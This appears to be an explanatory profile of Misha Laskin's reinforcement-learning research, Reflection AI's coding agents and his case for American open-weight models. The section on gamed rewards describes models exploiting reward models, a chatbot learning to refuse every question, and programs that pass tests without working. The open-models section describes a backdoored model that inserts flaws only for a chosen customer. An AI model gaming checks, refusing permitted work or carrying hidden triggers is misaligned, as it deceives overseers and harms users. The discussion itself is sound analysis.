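# Misha Laskin on coding agents, superintelligence and American open-weight models

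## What did Misha Laskin work on before he founded Reflection AI?

Misha Laskin is a reinforcement learning researcher and the chief executive of Reflection AI, which he founded in 2024 with Ioannis Antonoglou. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error. Laskin has argued publicly that AI systems that write software on their own are the way to superintelligence, by which he means an autonomous system that does most of the cognitive work people do on computers. He has also argued that the United States needs open-weight frontier models, which are models near the highest general capability of their time whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In October 2026, Reflection released an open-weight model called Beam.

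Laskin trained in theoretical physics at Yale and Chicago, according to *Misha Laskin, Reflection.ai*, a page for the Manifold podcast. He earned a doctorate but decided that physics had been the great problem of a century ago. He then started a company that built software to predict inventory for retailers, though he says in a 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, that he never cared much about the business. AlphaGo, the program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, drew him to AI. Its 37th move in one game looked like a blunder to everyone watching, but some ten moves later it turned out to have set up a win.

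Around 2018 or 2019 he picked a problem from a list OpenAI had published for outsiders and sent questions to researchers there until one introduced him to Pieter Abbeel, who runs a reinforcement-learning and robotics group at Berkeley. Abbeel took him on as a postdoc. Laskin then went to DeepMind, where his manager was Volodymyr Mnih, first author of the paper on the first deep-learning agent to play Atari games from the screen. His Sessionize speaker biography, *Misha Laskin*, lists his last post there as staff research scientist on the reinforcement-learning team for Gemini, Google's family of language models. He led the training of Gemini's reward models, while Antonoglou led its reinforcement learning from human feedback. He published his papers from these years under the name Michael Laskin.

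### The basic terms

Suppose someone asks a language model for a program that sorts a list of names. If the model writes the program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again until the list is sorted, it is working as an agent, an AI system that takes as many steps as it needs to reach a given goal. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts, and a test gives each one a reward of 1 if the list is sorted and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the actions in rewarded attempts more likely.

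If every attempt fails, RL has no successful attempts to make more likely. So the model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, including code. Post-training is the further training, including RL, that shapes the model for particular uses.

If the request were for a polite letter asking for the list, no test could show whether the letter was polite. Developers instead show people pairs of letters, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model's score is used in place of a test. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

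Laskin's agents at Berkeley were mostly neural networks that began with random weights and needed a great deal of practice to learn to move simulated robots. They were not trained on text.

### Learning from less data

Agents needed the most practice when they learned from images. An agent learns fairly fast from the joint positions and velocities of a simulated robot (its "state"), but far more slowly from a picture of the robot, although the picture contains much the same information. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) reasoned that a better way of encoding the picture should close the gap. Laskin and Aravind Srinivas contributed equally to the paper.

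CURL takes an observation from the agent's stored experience, which in the robot tasks is a stack of three consecutive frames of 100 by 100 pixels. It cuts two random squares of 84 by 84 pixels out of that stack, with the same coordinates for all three frames so that motion stays visible. An encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, converts one crop into a "query" $q$. A copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the original's, converts the other crop into the matching "key" $k_+$. Crops of other observations give the non-matching keys $k_i$. The encoder then trains to minimise a contrastive loss:

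$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\exp(q^\top W k_+) + \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and $q^\top W k$ measures how similar a query and a key are. The loss is small when a crop resembles the other crop of its own image more than crops of other images. (The paper omits the leading minus sign, but its pseudocode minimises the version above.) The ordinary RL algorithm trains the same encoder at the same time.

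The main test was the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking or catching a ball in a cup, each scored up to 1,000. After 100,000 steps on a task called finger-spin, the standard algorithm scored 811 from state but 179 from pixels, while CURL scored 767 from pixels. CURL's median score over six tasks was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a leading rival method that learns a model of its environment. On walking, however, CURL scored 403 after 100,000 steps, against 891 for the agent that saw the state, and needed 500,000 steps to come close.

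On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play each, CURL had a higher median score than SimPLe, a method that uses a learned model, at 17.5% of human performance against 14.4%. CURL's mean score was lower, at 38.1% against 44.3%.

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, then dropped the contrastive loss. Their method, RAD, randomly alters the images before they reach the RL algorithm and changes nothing else. Laskin, the first author, contributed equally with Kimin Lee. RAD beat CURL and the other image-based methods on all six main Control Suite tasks at both 100,000 and 500,000 steps, and it matched the agent given the state on 11 of 15 tasks. On the task of swinging up a pole, RAD scored 828 at 100,000 steps, compared with CURL's 582.

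The team also worked out why cropping helps. A crop both shifts the picture and hides its edges, and when they tested the two effects separately, nearly all the gain came from the shift. In some cases, two spare pixels for shifting the picture were enough. Ilya Kostrikov, Denis Yarats and Rob Fergus independently reached a similar result at about the same time, which makes the finding more credible.

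The team tested RAD on ProcGen instead of Atari. ProcGen is a set of games with computer-generated levels, where the agent has to play levels it has never seen. In BigFish, agents trained on 100 levels with random crops scored 5.4, while agents trained on 200 levels without crops scored 4.3. Altering the images helped much less in Jumper, where new levels have new maps as well as new scenery.

RAD's success raised the question of whether CURL needed its contrastive loss. Laskin and colleagues answered that RAD performs better when only the score on one task matters, because it optimises nothing else, but that CURL can also learn without a reward. They did not test this argument.

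Laskin also worked on speeding up training outside RL. In *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) trained the layers of a network separately. This cut the number of steps that must run one after another by up to a factor of ten in simple networks and two in a small transformer, but standard backpropagation usually reached the best final result.

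### Learning more than one task

An agent that learned to walk from fewer images still couldn't do other tasks. Researchers in language and vision had addressed this problem by training a model once on a large amount of unlabelled data, then adapting it to each task with a little more data. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark to test whether the same approach could work in RL. Laskin and Denis Yarats contributed equally, and another coin flip decided the order of their names.

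In URLB, an agent first spends up to two million steps in a simulated body with no task. Its only reward is one it computes itself, for example for movements whose outcome it failed to predict or for positions unlike those it has already visited. It then has 100,000 steps to learn a particular task, with rewards from that task. The twelve tasks are divided among a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. A score of 100% means the agent does as well as one that trained on the task itself for two million steps.

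None of the eight methods they tried solved it, and the best reached 40 to 70%. In 9 of 18 comparisons, the score stayed flat or fell with longer practice. When agents learned from state, starting from random weights did about as well as most of the methods.

The weakest family of methods tried to learn "skills", distinct behaviours that the agent can call up later. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, set out to repair it, with Laskin as first author. CIC stands for Contrastive Intrinsic Control. The agent receives a random vector $z$, the skill, and acts on it. Training aims to raise the mutual information between the skill and $\tau$, the agent's movement from one state to the next:

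$$I(\tau; z) = H(\tau) - H(\tau \mid z)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The first term is large when the agent's movements are varied overall, and the second is small when the skill largely determines which movement follows. For the first term, CIC rewards the agent for movements far from their nearest neighbours among earlier ones. For the second, it uses a contrastive loss much like CURL's, but matches movements with skills instead of crops with crops. In the team's tests, the behaviour collapsed when either part was removed.

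CIC scored 79% higher on URLB than the next-best skill method and 18% higher than the next-best method overall. Its advantage depended on having room for many skills. It did best with skill vectors of 64 numbers, and with fewer than ten it was no better than its predecessors. Later in 2022, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* reported near-optimal scores from images and pointed out a weakness in the benchmark. The environment hardly changes between practice and test, so an agent that has learned how its surroundings work already knows much of what it needs for the test. URLB therefore measures how fast an agent learns a new task in a familiar body, which is much narrower than general ability.

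These papers also contain Laskin's first published remarks on safety, which are brief. The RAD paper warns that if someone specifies a bad reward, "the more powerful the RL, the worse the outcome". The URLB paper adds that agents that practise without outside reward may develop behaviour that does not match human intent, and suggests using human preferences to constrain exploration.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), on which Laskin was sixth of nine authors, began a different approach to handling many tasks. It treated RL as a prediction problem of the kind language models solve. A transformer, the network design behind those models, learns to predict actions from recorded experience, laid out as a sequence in which each step has three entries: the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$ (all the reward still to come), the state and the action. To use it,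 one enters a desired return, lets the transformer choose an action, subtracts the reward received from that return, and repeats.

On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, the method averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for the leading conventional algorithm for learning from recorded data. On Atari, it was competitive in three of four games but far behind in Qbert, scoring 15.4 against 104.2. Chen and colleagues also found that imitating the best part of the recordings could work as well when data were plentiful, so the gain over plain imitation is smaller than the headline results suggest.

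A harder problem is stitching, where an agent that has seen one route from A to B and another from B to C has to combine them to get from A to C. Decision Transformer did something like this on a toy graph, where it found shortest paths after training only on random walks. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the method's "central limitation" and lists variants meant to address it.

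### Algorithm distillation

Another limit of Decision Transformer and its successors is that they do not get better with practice once trained. One successor, which plays many Atari games, needs new weights for a new game. Another, DeepMind's Gato, needs an expert's demonstration. This limit led to Laskin's most ambitious paper, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022), which attributes it to the training data. The transformers had been trained on skills already mastered, or on stretches of experience too short to show any improvement. Laskin and Luyu Wang contributed equally, with Laskin listed first and Mnih last.

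Their remedy was to record the learning itself. They ran an ordinary RL algorithm on each of many tasks and saved everything that happened, from the first random moves to mastery. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories from a context that spans several episodes (an episode is one complete try at the task). The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{n} \sum_{t} -\log P_\theta\left(a_{n,t} \mid h_{n,t-1},\, o_{n,t}\right)$$

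where $n$ numbers the tasks and $t$ the steps, $h$ is the history so far (observations, actions and rewards), $o$ is the current observation, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the transformer assigns to the action $a$ the learning agent really took.

The transformer learns purely by imitation, with no term for maximising reward, but the agent it imitates is still improving. After several poor episodes, that agent is likely to act slightly better, so to predict its next action well, the transformer must produce a slightly better policy (the rule for choosing actions) than the one in its context. To test this, the team froze the transformer's weights and let it act in a new task, starting with an empty context. Its own attempts filled the context, and it based each new prediction on them.

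The test worlds were small. In Dark Room, the agent stands in a 9-by-9 grid, knows its position and has 20 steps to find a goal it cannot see. Dark Key-to-Door adds an invisible key that the agent must find before an invisible door. This makes 6,561 possible tasks, and the transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze seen through a camera, with a hidden platform. Another test was a bandit, a row of ten levers with unknown payoffs. The good levers were nearly always odd-numbered in training and nearly always even-numbered in the test.

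The transformer improved by trial and error in every setting, with no change to its weights. In the Dark worlds it did as well as RL², a method that learns to learn through direct practice, which the team used as a rough upper bound. In Watermaze it came within 13% of RL². On the reversed bandit it did nearly as well as the hand-written rule it had learned from, while RL² did not generalize. An identical transformer trained only on expert play failed in most settings, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. Both results are good evidence that the improvement came from training on learning histories.

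The transformer also learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithms it had imitated. This was partly because those algorithms ran up to 100 copies of the agent in parallel and pooled their experience, whereas the transformer imitated the progress of a single copy. But when the team trained it on every tenth episode from the history of an agent with only one copy, the transformer still learned faster than its source. The original algorithms finished with slightly higher performance.

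These results come from small worlds. Apart from the bandit, in every test the agent had to find something hidden, in episodes of at most about 50 steps. Laskin and his colleagues wrote that most interesting tasks have long episodes, and that several of these episodes would not fit into the context of the transformers they used. Two years later Laskin told Sequoia Capital that he had expected long contexts to need a research breakthrough, but that computing power and scale had supplied them instead. Longer contexts remove that obstacle, but they are not evidence that the method works on tasks of realistic size.

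### Gemini and the missing breadth

On Gemini, Laskin worked on the reward models used to make a model that already had some ability at almost everything good at conversation. People ranked the model's answers, the reward models learned the rankings, and RL pushed the model towards answers that scored well. This worked as long as the model did not find ways to game the score. He and Antonoglou concluded that "there is nothing specific that was being done for chat". They thought the same procedure should strengthen other abilities too, given the right data. They left to try it on agents because they expected to move faster on their own.

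By then he had concluded that his old field, deep RL, had fallen short of its goal. Researchers had set out to build general agents, he told Sequoia Capital, but had ended up with agents that were each superhuman at one thing. He still considered AlphaGo, which combined learning with search, the deepest agent anyone had built, but it could not play tic-tac-toe. If a single task takes 6 billion steps of practice, nobody can collect the data for thousands of tasks. Language models got past this problem because the internet is, in effect, a huge collection of tasks. An encyclopedia article, for example, provides practice in describing events, and a programming forum provides practice in answering questions about code. Language models therefore had the breadth that RL agents lacked, though nothing in their training had made them reliable over many steps.

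## Why does Laskin think coding agents lead to superintelligence?

Laskin blames the unreliability of language-model agents on what he calls error accumulation. An agent has some chance of going wrong at each step, he told Sequoia Capital in 2024, and these chances compound until it can hardly ever finish a task worth doing. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task, then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

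$$P = p^n$$

An agent that is 95% reliable per step completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. The longest task it completes at least half the time grows from 13 steps to about 690. An improvement that is barely noticeable on short tasks therefore makes a very large difference on long ones.

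That calculation assumes an agent never corrects its errors. A programmer who mistypes a name gets an error message and fixes it, and an agent can do the same. If an agent errs on 5% of its steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.5% of its steps stay wrong, and it completes a 20-step task about 90% of the time instead of 36%. Laskin told Manifold in early 2025 that language models had begun to learn to correct themselves. He said that reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, had gone from backtracking badly to writing "wait" and trying something else.

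Some errors are much harder to repair because no error message reveals them. An agent that misreads the request at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong program.

### Learning plus search

When Laskin gave the Sequoia interview, the best coding agents had percentage scores in the high teens on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to fix problems that people have reported in real software. Developers mostly built these agents by prompting, which meant writing instructions that told the model what to do at each stage. Laskin thought this approach had limits, and he cited "the bitter lesson", an essay in which the RL researcher Rich Sutton argues that systems that make good use of more computing power eventually outperform systems built on their designers' rules of thumb.

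There are two ways to use that power, learning and search. Learning means training, and search means spending computation at the time of decision to explore several possible plans and choose the best. Laskin thought language models used learning but did not yet search in a way that improved with scale.

AlphaGo had both. *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile by Anthony Wing Kosner for Reflection's investor Sequoia Capital, describes how one neural network predicted good moves, another judged positions, and a search procedure simulated how the game might go on. The program first imitated human players and then improved through RL. Laskin sees the same two phases in a language model, where pretraining is the imitation and RL comes afterwards. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used no human games, but he doubts that most work allows this, because an agent without an exact reward needs imitation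 to get started.

By the time Reflection AI came out of stealth in March 2025, its emphasis had moved from search to RL. Its launch post, *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), proposes using RL to scale up what language models can do on their own, and does not mention search. Reasoning models, which learn through RL on problems with checkable answers, had appeared in the meantime. They try out and abandon ideas in their own text, so they do some of what search does without a separate search procedure.

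Laskin still thought this was a weak form of RL. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, thinks for a long time and then gives one answer, which he counts as a single step. An agent using a computer thinks, acts, sees what happened and thinks again, perhaps hundreds of times. Training it requires working out which of those actions contributed to the result.

Stephen Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, pointed out that R1's scores on competition mathematics seemed to level off as training went on. Laskin answered that RL curves tend to be log-linear, so each tenfold increase in training brings roughly the same gain, and that AlphaGo never stopped improving. He told Kosner that there is "basically no ceiling that we know of". A log-linear curve has no ceiling, but three more gains of the same size require a thousand times as much training. Laskin also attached two conditions, that the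 model tries reasonable strategies and that there is a trustworthy way to tell whether it has succeeded. Go met the second condition perfectly, so AlphaGo is weak evidence about tasks where success is harder to judge.

### Why start with code?

In 2024, Reflection was considering agents for the web, for code and for whole operating systems. Laskin chose code partly for practical reasons. Summify's *Solve coding, solve AGI*, a summary of his launch interview with the Latent Space podcast, reports that he finds code "ergonomic" for language models. Their training data already includes a lot of code, whereas training them to use a mouse would take large amounts of noisy new data. An agent can also rename a thousand files with three lines of code instead of clicking through menus for each one.

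Data for RL are also easier to find for coding. Laskin told Manifold that mathematics and textbook coding have large, varied pools of questions with known answers, and that nothing similar exists for tasks in a web browser.

The larger claim is about what follows from success. The launch post expects a superintelligent system to discover better ways of working as well, as AlphaGo did with its 37th move. Reflection AI argued there that a fully autonomous coding system requires advances such as better reasoning and repeated self-improvement, and that these "extend naturally to broader categories of computer work". Hence its two-step plan:

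1. Build a superintelligent autonomous coding system.
2. Use the blueprint to expand to all other kinds of work done on a computer.

Investors had put $130 million behind the company, according to *Beyond Code Generation*, a DevOps.com article on its first product.

The post offers no experiment to support the second step, and its argument conflates three claims. The first is that code is a means of action, so an agent that programs well can already operate a lot of other software. The second is that a model trained on code learns habits, such as planning and checking its work, that make it better at other things too. The third is more modest, and the word "blueprint" suggests it. It is that the method that worked for code will also work when applied to accounting or law.

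### When the model games the reward

The rules of Go determine who has won, but most work has no such rule. Laskin told Sequoia Capital that this is perhaps the main obstacle to an AlphaGo moment for language models. Developers instead use reward models like those he worked on for Gemini, but models trained with RL then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

His example is a chatbot that should decline certain sensitive questions. Its developers train the reward model on examples of polite refusals but forget to include sensitive questions that deserve an answer. The reward model learns that refusing is good, so in RL the chatbot earns a high reward whenever it refuses, and it may end up never answering anything. Laskin pointed to an OpenAI paper he considers underrated, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which found that models over-exploit their reward models at every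 scale and with every algorithm tested.

In his view, this also explains why nobody could simply add AlphaGo's search to a chatbot. A chess player who misjudges every position gains nothing by thinking ten moves ahead. If the reward model is poor, a stronger search will sooner find bad answers that the model scores highly.

The problem is easier with code because a computer can run a program and test it. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. If a test for a sorting program uses three lists, a program that just stores the three correct answers will pass. A program that really sorts, but fails whenever two names are the same, may pass too. Tests are also a poor measure of whether other engineers can maintain the code or whether the customer wanted it. Laskin concedes that code may pass its unit tests but "it can still be wrong".

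In the same interview he said that "safety is reliability". On this view, a system is safe if it does what its user intended and unsafe if it runs around someone's computer breaking things. This definition works well for accidents but less well for gamed rewards. An agent that has found a flaw in its tests may exploit it reliably, and it will seem to be improving on every measure its developers look at.

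A year later, Laskin still considered verifying rewards the most fundamental bottleneck in all of AI, according to TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025), a summary of a July interview. For theoretical physics, he said, someone would have to build a simulation of what working physicists do, together with the very few people who know, and he thought it would be hard to find anyone to pay for that.

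### Asimov

At launch, Reflection planned to build agents that did engineering work themselves. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Reflection* lists refactoring old code, writing and running tests, and fixing security holes, all well-defined tasks from a team's backlog. The first product, Asimov, came out in July 2025 and mainly answered questions about a company's software.

In *Introducing Asimov*, Reflection AI justified the change by saying that engineers in large codebases spend up to 70% of their time understanding and designing code and only about 10% writing it. By those figures, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would save at most a tenth of an engineer's time, while one that halved the time spent on understanding and design would save about a third. Reflection also argued that superintelligent code understanding has to come before superintelligent code writing. According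 to TBPN Digest, Laskin complained that existing coding agents had "amnesia" and began every session with no knowledge of the codebase or the organisation around it.

Asimov reads a company's code, design documents, GitHub discussions and chat history. When an engineer asks a question, many small agents with long contexts, called retrievers, look for relevant material. A single larger reasoning agent with a short context, called the combiner, turns what they find into an answer. Engineers can also tell Asimov to remember how some part of the system works, and the company controls who may edit these memories. Asimov runs inside the customer's own cloud, so the data stay there.

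Reflection had not yet pretrained a model of its own when it trained Asimov. Kosner recounts that it did the RL on open-weight models from other developers. This dependence later mattered a good deal to Laskin's case for American open models. Because Asimov's ability came partly from those developers' work, the product is a poor measure of what Reflection's RL added.

The evidence that Asimov worked well came from Reflection, which reported that in a blind test, maintainers of some of the largest open-source projects preferred its answers to those of other coding products 60 to 80% of the time. SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025) reports that in an internal survey, open-source developers favoured Asimov's responses on 82% of their prompts and those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 63%. These figures add up to more than 100%,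 so they can't be shares from a single head-to-head comparison, and it is hard to know what the gap between them means. The Decoder's *Reflection unveils Asimov, an AI agent built to track every step* notes that the survey was not independent and that Asimov also beat Cursor Ask, a rival tool.

SiliconANGLE points out that the comparison left out OpenAI's models, GitHub Copilot and Devin. A survey of open-source developers is also a weak test of Asimov's main selling point, its access to colleagues' private messages, because open-source projects hold much of their discussion in public. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, liked the idea of drawing on more than code but called it unproven, and he worried about an AI reading private messages.

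Laskin would say the real test is whether customers find the system useful. TBPN Digest reports that he dismissed chasing benchmark scores as an "ego play" and argued that a model which does well at olympiad problems is no more likely to be a good mathematician than a student who is good at exams. In its launch post, Reflection describes real-world evaluation as one of its core beliefs. Customers do bring problems that no benchmark designer would think of, but outsiders can't rerun a test on a bank's private codebase, so they have little to rely on besides the developer's own claims.

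### Does skill at code carry over?

Laskin himself raised the best objection to the two-step plan. He told Manifold that RL ties a system to the environment in which it trains. An agent that practises with particular tools, such as a code editor and a browser, gets very good with them but "loses generality". This had already happened with AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. An agent that has mastered code in this way may be no better at preparing a tax return.

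He replied that this is a limitation but perhaps also a benefit. An agent tied to its tools uses them in much more depth, and a company can build a good product on that. He guessed that OpenAI had made Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources, by further training a reasoning model on the tools the product uses. He also allowed that a model which learns to reason generally enough might cope with unfamiliar tools.

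This reply successfully defends the claim about method. AlphaZero is a good precedent because one algorithm mastered Go, chess and shogi, although it had to train separately for each game. But if every kind of work needs its own round of RL, it also needs its own tasks and its own trustworthy reward, which Laskin says are missing outside code and mathematics. Coding would then be the first of many separate projects, and each of the others would probably be harder.

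The reply gives less support to the claim that the skills themselves carry over. Laskin's scepticism about olympiads also counts against that claim. If RL on contest problems gives no reason to expect better research mathematics, it is not obvious why RL on software should improve legal work. He could answer that contests are artificial and that Reflection meant to train on real engineering. That is a fair distinction, but it is only a reason to expect better engineering, and he would still be hoping that the gains extend to law. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Reflection's Beam has since shown some gains on tasks it did not train on.

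The remaining claim, that agents can act through code, is the least ambitious of the three and the easiest to accept. An agent that can write programs can search documents, fill in spreadsheets and call other software, whether or not learning to code has improved its judgment about those tasks.

### The forecasts

In the 2024 interview, Laskin estimated that "something that resembles a digital AGI" (artificial general intelligence) was about three years away, or around 2027. He meant a single agent with the breadth of a language model and the depth of AlphaGo. One reason for his estimate was that experts had thought expert-level Go was decades away before AlphaGo achieved it. He also reasoned that researchers can't have run many experiments when the largest training run takes months and billions of dollars, so there must be a lot left to improve.

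In early 2025 he told Manifold that it would probably be "a matter of a couple of years" before a language model was superintelligent in some meaningful areas of knowledge work. He expected physics and mathematics to change sooner than other fields, but at the time he saw nothing close to a move 37. He had tried to get a reasoning model to reproduce the main result of his doctoral thesis, a term-by-term expansion of the density of electrons in an exotic state of matter. The model found the first two terms, which are in textbooks, but no prompt he tried got it to find the third, which he had discovered himself.

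By July 2025 he was describing a different goal. The notes to his No Priors podcast episode, Conviction's *Asimov*, describe superintelligence as already achieved "in an academic sense" and give Laskin's view that the next step should centre on users and their problems. In the same week, The MAD Podcast's *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence* (2025) presented his aim as "organizational" superintelligence, an oracle that knows a company's systems as well as its best engineer does. This is a much smaller goal than the universal agent of 2024, and a company could have such an oracle by 2027 without the earlier forecast coming true.

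He also gave different impressions of how close coding agents were to full autonomy. The models and techniques for it "are already here", according to the abstract of a talk listed on Sessionize. But at Asimov's launch, he said the field was in a "semi-autonomous phase" in which agents were only starting to work.

Events have mostly supported Laskin's view of coding. Kosner writes that every major laboratory now combines language models with RL, which was an unusual bet when Reflection started. By June 2026 developers were comparing their models on long-horizon coding benchmarks, which test the kind of extended work that error accumulation was supposed to rule out. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, dates an inflection point to November 2025 and treats software engineers as bellwethers for other people who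 work with information. The second claim is close to Laskin's two-step plan, but it is a prediction about jobs and does not show that skill at coding carries over to other work.

Willison also observes that testing is now the bottleneck and that software has become harder to evaluate. This fits Reflection's own figures on how engineers spend their time. If writing code was only a tenth of the job, agents that write it many times faster will not produce finished software many times faster, because someone still has to decide what to build and check whether it works.

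## Why does Laskin say the United States needs open-weight frontier models?

In October 2025, seven months after launching as a coding company, Reflection raised $2 billion and said it would build open-weight frontier models. The round valued it at $8 billion, up from about $545 million in the previous one. Laskin was promising an "American DeepSeek", according to TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), a summary of an interview from that week.

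Accounts differ on who led the round. WSGR, the law firm that advised Reflection, names Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Biswas's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding* originally called Nvidia a lead investor too, but the Reuters news agency withdrew that in a correction. TBPN Digest names the investment firm DST and a second fund. Open Source For You's *Nvidia Backs Reflection AI With $800M In Pursuit Of Open-Weight AI* puts Nvidia's share of the round at $800 million. Riley's (2026) *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* cites the Financial Times as reporting that Nvidia had invested a total of $800 million by October 2026. If both are right, Nvidia put nothing into the larger round that followed.

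### From coding agents to an open lab

Asimov's dependence on other developers' open-weight models became a problem during 2025, when Reflection's founders decided that the West had stopped producing good enough ones. Antonoglou told Turing Post (2026) that RL at the frontier needs a very powerful model to start from, and Meta's Llama 4 was not especially strong. Meta then moved towards closed models. The best remaining open models were Chinese, and Reflection could not credibly sell a product built on one to its intended customers, governments and regulated companies. Laskin told Kosner that the technology Reflection had meant to rely on "no longer existed". The company therefore set out to pretrain its own model from scratch, on tens of trillions of tokens.

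Laskin kept the emphasis on RL and agents. Adhimi reports in *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence* that Reflection AI still planned to move from coding to general agentic reasoning. Superintelligence also remained the goal, but the company now says on its research page that openness will keep the technology's power from being "captured by a few".

That concern was new. Turing Post found no mention of openness in the March 2025 announcement by Lightspeed, one of Reflection's investors. A problem with its own supplies led Reflection to its public argument, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to reject it.

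Turing Post calls the change both rational and dangerous. A coding company can sell a product while it improves its models, but Reflection had chosen to compete in pretraining, where its rivals had more computing power, more data and more room for mistakes. When asked about applications, Antonoglou said they "will follow".

### The argument

Laskin's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The best open-weight models come from China.
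2. Many companies and governments want AI that they can own and run themselves.
3. Law, procurement rules or distrust keep many of them from using Chinese models.
4. Whoever supplies the open models sets the standard that the rest of the world builds on.
5. So an American lab has to build an open model at the frontier.

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim about China. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, looked at usage rankings from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The most used open models came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent, all Chinese companies. Nvidia's Nemotron was the highest-ranked American model, in sixth place, and the next was OpenAI's gpt-oss, in 19th. The rankings leave out models that companies run on their own servers, so they are weak evidence of what the banks and ministries Laskin hopes to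 supply are using.

Chinese models also lead other open models on quality. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, puts Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro first among open models on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from many benchmarks. According to Willison (2026) in *Oxide and Friends*, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed in July that open models could "stand toe-to-toe" with closed frontier ones. But Forlini wrote in October that open models still trail closed ones in many cases.

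### Renting and owning

Laskin compares closed models to rented housing. The developer meters the customer's use and can limit it or raise the price. A customer with open weights can run the model on its own machines, train it further on private data and keep one version for as long as it likes. Laskin told Kosner that a large bank would not want to rent what will be "the single most important IP asset you have".

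Companies that rent a model can lose access to it. In 2026, Anthropic shut off access to its most powerful models after the Trump administration threatened to block foreign nationals from using them, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). A foreign company that had built its work around those models could have done nothing about it. Forlini also reports that large companies are moving towards open models to control their data and costs.

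Turing Post suggested to Antonoglou that even committed supporters of open source use closed models in their daily work. He agreed, and said people want the best model available. If he is right, customers will choose to own a model only if it is nearly as good as the closed ones. Most of them will still have to rent the chips to run it on, but because they hold the weights, they can move to another data centre.

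None of this is a reason to prefer an American model. A bank that downloads Kimi K3 owns its copy as securely as it would own an American one, and Moonshot can't raise the price of using it.

### Who cannot use a Chinese model?

Laskin says the United States needs open-weight frontier models because many companies effectively can't use Chinese ones. According to TBPN Digest, he cited legal exposure, doubts about where the training data came from, and the difficulty of satisfying compliance departments. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) likewise describes Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models.

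Some of these barriers are formal. In early 2025, for example, Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek's services. But those bans were largely a response to the risk of sending data to China, and an agency that runs downloaded weights on its own servers sends nothing there. Many private companies face no bar. According to the notes to Core Memory's *The Open Source AI Model For The West* (2025), a podcast interview with Laskin, Chinese models seem to have become the basis for much corporate work in the United States. The locked-out market therefore consists mainly of governments, their contractors and heavily regulated industries, and is much smaller than the whole market for open models.

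Laskin also argues that an open model can be a security risk even when it runs on the customer's own servers. He calls open models Trojan horses, partly because a state could train deceptive behaviour into the weights. A model might almost always write sound code and insert a flaw only when it recognises a particular customer, and testing might never trigger the flaw. He gives no example of a Chinese model that does this, but a defence ministry could reasonably refuse to take the risk.

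### Who sets the standard?

When Reflection announced its funding, Laskin told TechCrunch that if America did nothing, someone else would build the global standard of intelligence. He reasons that a model brings other technology with it. Kosner gives the example of DeepSeek's V4, whose release reportedly slipped by months while engineers adapted it to Huawei's Ascend chips. A country that adopts such a model has more reason to buy Huawei's chips and the software written for them.

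Reflection likes to compare open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Linux lasted because so much other software depends on it, which makes it hard to replace. Language models have so far been much easier to replace. FutureSearch notes that the top open model changes every month or two, and a developer who uses OpenRouter can often switch by changing the model's name in a line of code. A ministry that has trained a model on its own records and bought chips to suit it would find switching much harder. The claim about standards is therefore plausible for the customers Laskin wants most, but weak for the developers who make up most of OpenRouter's traffic.

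Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, sees the contest differently in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. If he is right, an open model matters less in itself than for the chips it leads people to buy. This fits Laskin's Huawei example well, but it also suggests that Nvidia is the American company with the most to gain.

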